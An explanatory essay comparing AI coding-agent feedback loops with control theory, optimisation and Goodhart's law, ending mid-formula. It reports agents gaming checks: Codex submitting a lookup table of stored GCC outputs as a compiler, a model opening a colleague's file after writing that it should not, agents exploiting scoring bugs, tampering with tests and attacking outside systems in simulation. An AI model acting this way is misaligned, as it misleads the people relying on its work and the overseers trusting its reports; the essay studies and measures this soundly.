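# How AI agents in feedback loops game their checks or fail to converge, compared with known failures in control, optimisation and economics

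## What a feedback loop is and the two ways it goes wrong

A feedback loop is a process that uses its own measured result to choose its next action. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating up or down. This changes the temperature, and the thermostat takes another reading. Control engineers study these loops, and people in optimisation and economics study similar processes, such as a search that keeps whichever design scores best or a firm that pays its staff by a measured result.

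Programmers now build such loops around AI agents. An agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run commands. The agent attempts a task, an automated check scores the result, and the agent tries again until the check passes. This can fail in two ways. The loop can settle on work that passes the check but isn't what the person wanted, or it can fail to settle at all. Both failures are much older than language models, and researchers in control, optimisation and economics have learned a good deal about them, including some theorems. It is less clear how much of this applies to agents, and the answer differs from one failure to the next.

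### The parts of a loop

The goal of a thermostat is a comfortable room, but its thermometer measures only the air temperature at one spot on one wall. That temperature is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The controller turns the reading into a correction. Its gain is the size of the correction it makes for a given measured error, and its delay is the number of steps between an error and the controller's response to it.

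A coding agent fixing a bug edits the code, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits again. The parts correspond as follows.

| Part | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A comfortable room | Software that does what its owner wants |
| Process | The room and its heater | The code under repair |
| Sensor, or check | The thermometer | A test suite, or a model that judges the work |
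| Controller | The circuit that compares reading and setting | The language model and the program that runs it |
| Gain | Heat added per degree of measured error | Amount of code changed per reported failure |
| Delay | Time for the heat to reach the thermometer | Edits made between a mistake and its correction |
| Stop rule | None | The check passes, or the turns or the money run out |

People disagree about which part of an agent is the controller. The program around the model, usually called the harness, determines what text the model receives, which tools it can call and when it retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness the controller and treats the model as a random policy that the harness governs, because the model keeps nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into its input. The paper reports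 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another. The harnesses also differed in tools and context, so the scores do not isolate the effect of feedback. When comparing failures, it is simpler to treat the model and harness together as the controller, because the correction that reaches the code depends on both.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a command that combines a check with a stop rule. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the user types /goal and a condition, such as "all tests in a certain folder pass". After each of the agent's turns, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns a verdict. "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work with the judging model's reason as guidance. "Met" ends the loop, and so does "impossible", which counts as a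 failure. The user can include a limit in the condition, such as 20 turns. The judging model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge the code only from the transcript of the agent's work.

The person setting up such a loop has to replace the goal with a proxy at the outset. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the same feature in OpenAI's coding tool, sensibly recommends a measurable outcome and a source of evidence such as tests or a benchmark. Whatever the tests leave out then has no influence on when the loop ends. A coding loop also stops the first time its check passes, so a single false pass can end it with the goal unmet, whereas a thermostat keeps measuring all winter and can correct for a false reading minutes later.

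Everything above describes a run-time loop, in which the agent retries a task while its weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) stay fixed. The agent can carry information from one attempt to the next only through the conversation or through files. In a training loop, the developer lets the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A bad check in a run-time loop spoils a piece of work, whereas one in a training loop can alter the model and may cause damage in tasks unrelated to the check.

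### From a shell script to "loop engineering"

Agents ran in loops before the practice had a name. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to March 2024, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng reported that GPT-3.5 in an agent loop scored up to 95.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-4, the stronger model, scored 67.0% without the loop.

A cruder version caught on. In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line shell script that feeds a prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit and starts it again with the same file. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley named the technique after a character in *The Simpsons*. Each run starts with an empty context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so the loop's memory consists of files, which hold the specifications, a to-do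 list and the code. Tests, compilers and type checkers reject bad code, and Huntley calls anything that does this back pressure. The script has no stop rule. According to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, if the user leaves it on too long, the agent starts producing oddities such as support for post-quantum cryptography, an effect Huntley calls overbaking.

In spring 2026 the vendors built loops into their products. Claude Code gained a /loop command in March. On 30 April Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the new Codex command as OpenAI's version of Huntley's loop, which runs until Codex judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. OpenAI made /goal generally available on 21 May, as gihyo.jp (2026) reported, and Claude Code added its own /goal the same month. Unlike /goal, /loop re-runs a prompt on a timer, as Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*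 explains. A timer alone supplies no feedback, so if each run ignores what happened in the previous one, the user has only a scheduled job.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview that his job was now to write loops. A few days later, in June, *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) named the practice and defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Osmani wanted a separate agent to do the checking, because a model judges its own code too leniently, and he warned that even then a report of "done" does not prove the work is finished.

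Lulla and colleagues reviewed 11 practitioner sources and found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits of agent loops, though loops may well help. The sources relied on self-reports, such as about 1,300 agent-written code changes a week at the payments company Stripe, or 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. They largely agree on what a good loop contains, but several build on Osmani's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lulla and colleagues also searched 36,487 open-source repositories and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217 of them, or 0.59%. The true share is probably higher, because a loop that runs on a developer's own machine may leave no trace in the repository. The team has designed a controlled experiment but has not yet run it.

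### A thermometer that reads too warm

A small calculation separates the two failures. Let e be the true error, the room's temperature minus the temperature its occupant wants. The thermometer has a constant bias b, so it reads e + b. At each step the controller subtracts k times the reading, where k is the gain:

new e = e − k(e + b)

Adding b to both sides turns this into a statement about readings:

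new reading = (1 − k) × old reading

After n steps the reading is (1 − k)ⁿ times its starting value. It shrinks to zero from any starting point exactly when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. This assumes each correction takes effect at once; delay narrows the range. With k between 0 and 1, the reading approaches zero from one side. With k between 1 and 2, it overshoots zero by less each time. At exactly 2 it swings back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

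Where does the loop settle? At a reading of zero, e + b = 0, so e = −b. The gain has dropped out.

Suppose the thermometer reads 2 degrees too warm and the room starts 6 degrees too cold. With k = 0.5, the true error runs −6, −4, −3, −2.5 and on toward −2. With k = 1.5, it runs −6, 0, −3, −1.5, −2.25 and also ends up at −2. In this second case the room was at exactly the right temperature after one step, but the faulty reading made the controller cool it to 3 degrees below the target. With k = 2.5, the errors run −6, 4, −11, 11.5, and the loop never settles.

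Good control therefore cannot correct a biased sensor. The thermometer's reading differs from the true temperature by b at every step, however well the controller works. Tuning k changes whether the loop settles and how quickly, but only a better thermometer changes where it settles. Even a perfect thermometer would not make a loop with k = 2.5 settle.

Definitions of stability for agents can blur the difference between settling and reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues call an agent run stable if its expected distance from the states that satisfy the goal never increases. If the room starts at the right temperature with k = 0.5, the loop settles at 2 degrees too cold without oscillating, yet their definition makes it unstable. It seems better to use "convergence" to mean only that a loop settles to a fixed result, whether or not that result is the goal.

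### Passing the check and meeting the goal

A coding agent has no single number e, but its results show the same separation. Its work can pass or fail the check and meet or miss the goal, giving four combinations.

A loop's check is reliable if it passes only when the job is done. Anthropic, for example, suggests /goal for jobs like moving a module to a new programming interface until every call compiles and the tests pass. This check works if the tests cover everything that the module's users rely on.

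While Huntley was using his loop to build a compiler, it sometimes passed its checks without meeting the goal. The agent kept writing placeholder functions, which compile but do little else. He blames the training loop, writing that models have learned to chase their reward and that the reward is code that compiles. This is a practitioner's guess, and he offers no test of it. Raising the score by means that do not serve the goal is proxy gaming, whatever its cause. A run can also pass without achieving the goal when no gaming is involved. Lulla and colleagues found workflow runs that GitHub had marked as successful although the agent step had been skipped or had ended without doing the requested work.

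A loop can also produce work that fails the check and misses the goal. Huntley warns readers that they will sometimes wake up to a codebase that does not compile and that the loop cannot fix. More attempts do not always help, because the fault may lie in the instructions. His own specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing situations, and he noticed only after a month of wasted runs.

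In the remaining case, the work is right and the check rejects it. Huntley's agent searches the code for missing features, and he reports that a common failure is wrongly concluding that an existing feature is absent. The agent may then write the feature a second time. Like the room at k = 1.5, the loop had the right answer and moved away from it. Tests also reject correct work when they require something that the task description never mentioned. Lulla and colleagues plan to screen their benchmark tasks for such tests before they run their experiment.

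### Selection and control

The word "loop" covers two different activities, and older results about one do not necessarily apply to the other. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls them selection and control. Simulated annealing, an optimisation algorithm, is an example of selection. It constructs a candidate solution, gets a score for it, tries another, and outputs one after many rounds. Evaluating a candidate does not change how good the later ones are, and only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control because it flies a single path, each adjustment changes which adjustments remain possible, and it cannot try again after a miss.

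Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it plays one game in which every move counts, but it uses selection to pick each move, by scoring many possible ones. The distinction is useful even though Demski does not claim a clean boundary and ends the essay still somewhat confused about the whole issue. One unclear case is a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. His playing does not change the odds, which looks like selection, but he pays for every bad choice, and Demski counts the case as control.

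An agent loop involves both selection and control. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives a sample instruction to check a feedback channel for bug reports every hour, have agents explore three solutions to a bug in separate copies of the code, and have a judge review them. Choosing among the three solutions is selection, and the rejected versions can be discarded without consequences. The hourly routine is control because once a fix ships, the next reports come from people using the changed software, and nobody can unsend a reply to a user.

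Even a plain retry can either treat the failed attempt as a discarded candidate or build on it. When a codebase is broken, Huntley decides whether to reset it to an earlier state and restart the loop, or to write new prompts that might rescue it. If he tries the rescue, the size and timing of each correction matter from then on, as they do for the missile. A biased check does harm in both cases, but oscillation is not possible when a judge is choosing among three independent candidates, though the judge can still pick the wrong one.

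Any result from an older field carries over to agent loops as mathematics, as a mechanism or only as a resemblance. It carries over as mathematics if the loop satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because the conclusion then follows. It carries over as a mechanism if the same causes are at work but the equations do not fit. Otherwise there is only a resemblance, and a remedy from the older field may do nothing for agents. One part of the thermometer example is as true of a coding agent as of a heater, because any loop that rests only when its check is satisfied will rest wherever the check is satisfied, even if the check is wrong. The range from 0 to 2 does not carry over as mathematics, because it requires a numerical error and a constant gain, and a coding agent has neither.

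## Agents that pass the tests without doing the job

Saying exactly what is wrong with the placeholder functions that Huntley's agent wrote takes two scores, one for the check and one for the goal, and a rule for comparing them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied a rule for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a developer rewards an agent for good behaviour. They call an agent's way of choosing actions its policy. Let P be the average reward that a policy earns on the proxy, and T its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, a and b, such that

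P(b) > P(a) and T(b) < T(a)

Switching from a to b then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

The definition covers what could happen, whatever way the agent searches, so a hackable proxy does no harm if the agent never finds b. It is also slightly narrower than proxy gaming, which includes raising the score without changing how well the goal is met. Placeholders are usually an example of this, since they don't make the program worse.

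### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. This proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1, while the true value of its work falls from 2 to 1. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is not hackable. Roughly, the owner can leave rooms out of the reward if their combined value does not exceed the value of any single rewarded room.

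Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom averages 1.5 on both, so it does better on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing in each situation, so outside these two cases, some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. When the agent has only a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist, but it isn't obvious in advance which ones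 they are.

Hardly any test suite could meet this standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and argues that a good definition would count a result as hacking only if its true reward falls below a set threshold. The criticism is fair if the aim is to sort good checks from bad ones, because nearly every check would fail. But the stricter definition works well for judging a single change to a program, since it needs only two versions of the program and two scores for each.

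### Gaming, error, incapacity and tampering

Bad work can get a good score for several reasons. The agent may have misread the specification and built the wrong thing in good faith. It may have been unable to do the job and passed only the easy tests. It may have gamed the check. Or it may have tampered with the check by changing the test file or the scoring program, so that the result no longer depends on the work.

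One way to tell gaming from honest error is to imagine rerunning the agent from the start with different visible tests of the same features. An agent that had misread the specification would make much the same mistake again, but code written only to pass the old tests would change with the tests.

Incapacity is harder to separate from gaming, because an agent that can't do a job honestly has more to gain from a shortcut. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When METR asked them about it, the models showed that they knew users would not want this, and they disavowed such strategies. So they had understood the request, whether or not they could have carried it out properly.

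Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the distinction between tampering and other gaming somewhat imprecise, since a reward could in principle penalise tampering like any other act. The distinction still matters in practice because hidden tests expose gamed work only if the agent can't rewrite those tests too.

All of this falls under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided the law into four variants, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

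- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing by the proxy also selects for whatever separates them, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
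- Adversarial: someone with other aims manipulates the proxy.

A single failure can belong to more than one variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out the adversarial variant because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate anything. It warned that its results might not hold once models could do so, and agents now can.

### SpecBench: 30 programs and two sets of tests

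In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in coding agents by hiding some of the tests from them. All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three helped create AIDE, one of the search methods they evaluated.

In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, the agent gets a written specification, skeleton code and a set of visible tests that it can use to improve its work. Each visible test exercises one feature. In the database task, for example, separate tests cover selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results. The held-out tests combine these features in a single query. An agent can foresee these tests because the specification describes users combining features in this way, and they are possible to pass because a reference program passes both sets. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

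The smallest task is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool they paired with several other models. Every model could score at or near the maximum on the visible tests for every task, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

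The clearest example of gaming came from one run in which Codex had to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a table. The 2,900-line "compiler" it submitted looked up each incoming program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, which managed the search, chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. If the held-out score stands in for the true reward, the two programs fit Skalse's definition, because switching from the compiler to the table raised the proxy by 44 points and lowered the true reward by 43. The case is extremal, because passing the tests indicates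 a working compiler only among programs that compile things, and it is arguably adversarial too.

The gap also grew with the size of the job. The abstract of *SpecBench* gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, while the body gives 27 and specifies that this is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The figure therefore doesn't measure growth in the typical gap, though the average also rose with size. Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000. Zhao and colleagues think the gap grows because the possible interactions between features multiply faster than the tests of single features. That seems plausible, and it would also explain the loose fit, since some large programs divide neatly into modules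 and some small ones don't.

### Longer searches and different ones

Giving agents more steps to repair brittle code did not eliminate the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Zhao and colleagues compared three search methods. AIDE grows a tree of versions and extends the most promising. Linear is Huntley's loop, which keeps revising one version and returns the last. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps whichever version scored best on the visible tests. No method was safest for every agent. With Claude Code the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. All three methods work from the visible score, and picking the highest score from many attempts creates a separate statistical problem even when no agent cheats.

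An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in the appendix, shows the effect of length more starkly. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the kernel alone, and the goal was faster training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a gain on the proxy but none on the goal rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Some of these cases probably did not involve gaming, because a faster kernel can make no difference to training if it takes up little of the total time.

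The team also had the model review its own history for signs of gaming each time the score improved. This cut the gaming rate on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second benchmark, which covers algorithm design.

### Gamed, or only unfinished?

The lookup table is an easy case, but Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs and found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables and group results, but it could not group by a column that came from the join.

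An honest programmer of modest ability would also leave a gap between the two sets of tests, by getting single features working first and then failing to combine them. *SpecBench* nevertheless counts the whole 65-point gap as reward hacking, because a program that meets the specification would pass both sets. But failing to meet the specification does not show that a program gamed the tests, and Zhao and colleagues themselves write that this database was not a deliberate hack.

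A different set of single-feature tests would probably have led the agent to build the same disconnected pieces, so the work is better described as unfinished. The loop stopped too early because its check covered too little. The specification did mention using the features together, and the agent neglected this, but neglecting a requirement is a different fault from building a table of answers.

One experiment gives evidence on whether the agents could have finished the job. Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents had the ability and lacked only a reason to use it. (The task has 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points.) On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Better tests were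 not enough on those tasks, and it seems more likely that the agents lacked the ability.

A gap between visible and held-out scores can also appear without any gaming, when an agent has never seen the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On the *SpecBench* task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The standard collection contains only valid programs.

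The gap therefore measures how far a visible score overstates the work. Anyone relying on a coding loop needs to know this, but the gap doesn't measure how often agents game the tests. A gap of zero doesn't mean success either, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

### An answer file that nobody forbade

Held-out tests don't detect an agent that gets the right answer in the wrong way. Suppose someone asks an agent where a photograph was taken, and the agent finds a file on the computer containing the coordinates and copies them. The answer is correct, so it will pass any test. Reading the file was sensible if the person wanted the location, but it was gaming if they wanted to know how well the agent can place photographs by eye. It would be gaming in that case even if no rule forbade reading the file.

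Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built the benchmark in *CheatBench* around the second situation. Each environment has a hard task, a framing that makes clear the agent should do the work itself, and usually a planted clue that leads to the answer. In the photograph task, the prompt describes a tournament in which players use visual clues, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent may notice the metadata, but trying to read or use the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

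Most of the prompts do not explicitly ban cheating. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer does not list every forbidden act, and that a ban would turn the exercise into a test of instruction-following and hint that someone was checking. This is reasonable, but it means that the agent has to infer the goal, and a small change of wording can alter what it infers. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players, instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms as an earlier prompt had.

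Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work also often reduced cheating substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem because developers have made models follow instructions almost too closely. If one sentence stops an agent from using a file, the agent may simply have treated the file as allowed.

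Misunderstanding cannot explain every case. In a protein-design task presented as an assessment by a manager, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, then opened it with its next command.

### Why the rates differ so much

Overall scores on *CheatBench* ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Figures from other studies are quite different.

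Gray Swan, an AI security company, includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, by which it means exploiting loopholes to score well without really completing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

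The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. All five models cheated some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

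| Study | Where the shortcut comes from | What counts | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly clues planted in hard tasks | Trying to take it, even without an explicit ban | 11.2% to 77.9% |
| Gray Swan, as iAfrica reports | 25 test scenarios | Exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task | 0.8% for the best model, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| AISI | Whatever the model finds in a cyber evaluation | Going out of scope or breaking a stated rule | 14.1% for GPT-5.4 |

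An agent's cheating rate is the probability that it comes across a shortcut multiplied by the probability that it then takes it. Phan and colleagues deliberately raised the first probability by planting clues, and they also made the tasks hard to complete honestly. In one task, the agent must prove an open conjecture and has access to a supposed proof. Even Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 62% of the time in the mathematics category. AISI planted no clues, and the models it tested could often complete the task without cheating.

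The rule for counting matters as much. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), another study of cyber tasks, counts failed attempts to cheat and web searches evidently meant to find a solution. It contrasts this with an earlier audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who found that 16 of 464 successful runs on one benchmark (3.4%) had looked up a published solution or overwritten tests. Auditing only successful runs misses agents that tried to cheat and failed. AISI counts attempts too, but it uses a language model to spot them and describes its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some.

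The overall *CheatBench* score can mislead because it weights ten categories equally, and one of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model's estimates shift toward the user's opinion rather than how often it cheats. The average also hides large differences between categories, such as GPT-6 Sol cheating in 100% of creative-writing runs and in none of the software tasks. Scores also depend on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's model, averaged 41.6% in Meta's own coding tool and 96.6% in a general-purpose one.

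The 47% for GPT-6 Astra and the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra belong to different versions, so the difference could reflect better training, easier scenarios or both. The benchmarks agree better on models that appear in both under the same name. Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower cheating rate than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on each benchmark, although the last two swap places. It seems safe to conclude that some current models cheat much less than others, but a single percentage is a poor guide to how often an agent will cheat in somebody's own loop.

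### Do stronger agents game more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated environments with deliberately faulty rewards. Skalse and colleagues report that the faulty reward led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. More capable agents tended to score higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. Sometimes both rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

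Zhao and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern on *SpecBench*, where models with better scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, although even the best still had one. When every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is about 100% minus the held-out score, so any improvement in a model's programming shrinks the gap. Pan's agents still had room to raise their proxy scores, and the stronger ones raised them further.

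The opposite extreme is a task that nobody can do honestly. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. This makes sense because extra skill can raise the score on such a task only through cheating.

*CheatBench* lies in between, and it compares how often different generations of models find a shortcut and how often they then take it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer of the planted clues than three current models and acted less often on those they found. However, older models do not reliably avoid cheating. Across all the examples that Phan and colleagues evaluated, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of photograph tasks and 5% of protein-design tasks.

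AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more. This fits the other results. A more capable agent is better both at doing the work honestly and at finding ways around it, and which of these its score reflects depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. The agent's willingness to take shortcuts is a separate factor, which developers can influence.

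### Whether a trained agent is after the reward

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that want reward. This is an objection to explaining the behaviour above by a desire for reward, much as Huntley did with his placeholders. In training, Turner argued, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. The trained agent need not represent the reward or care about it, just as a dog trained with biscuits may come to enjoy fetching sticks. An agent rewarded for passing tests might end up wanting tests to pass, or it might pick up a habit of special-casing awkward inputs, or just become a better programmer.

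The objection matters for training loops because the model may never be shown its score during training, and its success there does not establish what it ends up aiming at. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Zhao and colleagues cite the result that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Training can evidently make gaming more common, but we would expect such a rise whether the model had come to want reward or training had only strengthened some bad habits.

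Other evidence suggests more strongly that agents can learn to seek reward. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned, which suggests that the agents had some idea of who was grading them. Phan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents trained on deliberately vulnerable environments went on to attack outside systems, in simulation, to get higher rewards. Both findings are compatible with Turner's view, since he denied only that training with rewards automatically produces reward-seeking.

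Gaming is easier to explain in a run-time loop, because the agent sees the check, or at least its results, and is usually instructed to satisfy it. In the photograph task, the aim given in the prompt is to finish with the highest score. An agent that works toward that score may simply be following instructions, so it can game the check even if training has not made it want reward.

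## Why choosing the highest score overstates the result

A loop can overstate its results even if the agent never games its checks. Suppose an agent writes several versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error, because a test suite covers only part of what the program has to do. The winning version usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because error raised its score. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if the scores of all the versions taken together are not.

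Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows this advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

### The best of a hundred

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let s be an option's score and v its true value, and assume that each score equals the true value on average. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

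s(w) − v(w) ≥ s(w) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because v(b) is at least as large as v(w), and the second because s(w) is at least as large as s(b). The last quantity averages zero because b doesn't depend on the scores. The winner's overstatement therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can change which option wins.

With normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are three equally good options, and 1.54 when there are ten. Equal options are the worst case, because only luck separates them. The overstatement shrinks when the options differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006, because their simulation contained a mistake. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction changed the overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54.

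An agent's attempts usually differ in quality, so a better model of a loop lets both quality and error vary. Suppose true quality and the check's error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, the winner's true quality averages half of that score, about 1.77, and the rest is the check's error.

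| Attempts | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Under these assumptions, more attempts raise both the true quality of the chosen result and the amount by which its score overstates that quality. Cost is therefore the only reason to stop searching. But it would be a mistake to promise a customer a quality of 3.55, because that is the score, and the true quality is lower.

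Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst moves each score toward the value she would have expected before seeing it, moving noisier scores further. In the example she would halve every score. Halving corrects the forecast without changing the choice, but the choice can change if some scores are noisier than others. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and for a test suite nobody really knows. It is easier to score the winner once on tests that played no part in the choice.

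The proof applies to a loop that picks among finished candidates if the check is unbiased, but test suites are often biased. If every version lacks a feature that the suite never tests, all the scores are too high even before selection, and choosing the highest adds the optimiser's curse to that error. But versions written by the same model probably share many of their errors, which reduces the curse because shared errors don't affect which version scores highest.

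### When more attempts make things worse

True quality keeps rising in the table because the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. If either condition fails, the rise can stop or reverse.

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is a fake, like the table of stored outputs that Codex submitted as a compiler, and that the other attempts are as before. Each fake has a true quality of −3 but a score of 10, which is high enough to win whenever a fake is present. Ten attempts will hardly ever include a fake, but 100 include one about 10% of the time and 1,000 about 63% of the time. The winner's expected true quality is 1.05 after 10 attempts, 1.32 after 100, −1.05 after 1,000 and −3 after 10,000. It peaks at about 1.4, near 50 attempts, while the expected score keeps rising with more attempts.

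These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. If fakes are rare, outscore all honest work and are worse than an average attempt, searching helps at first but does harm if it goes on too long. The same thing can happen to an engineer whose optimiser finds an error in a simulator. It may also partly explain why longer searches in *SpecBench* left more kernels that improved only on the proxy.

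Errors can also ruin a search without being related to quality, if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error X heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

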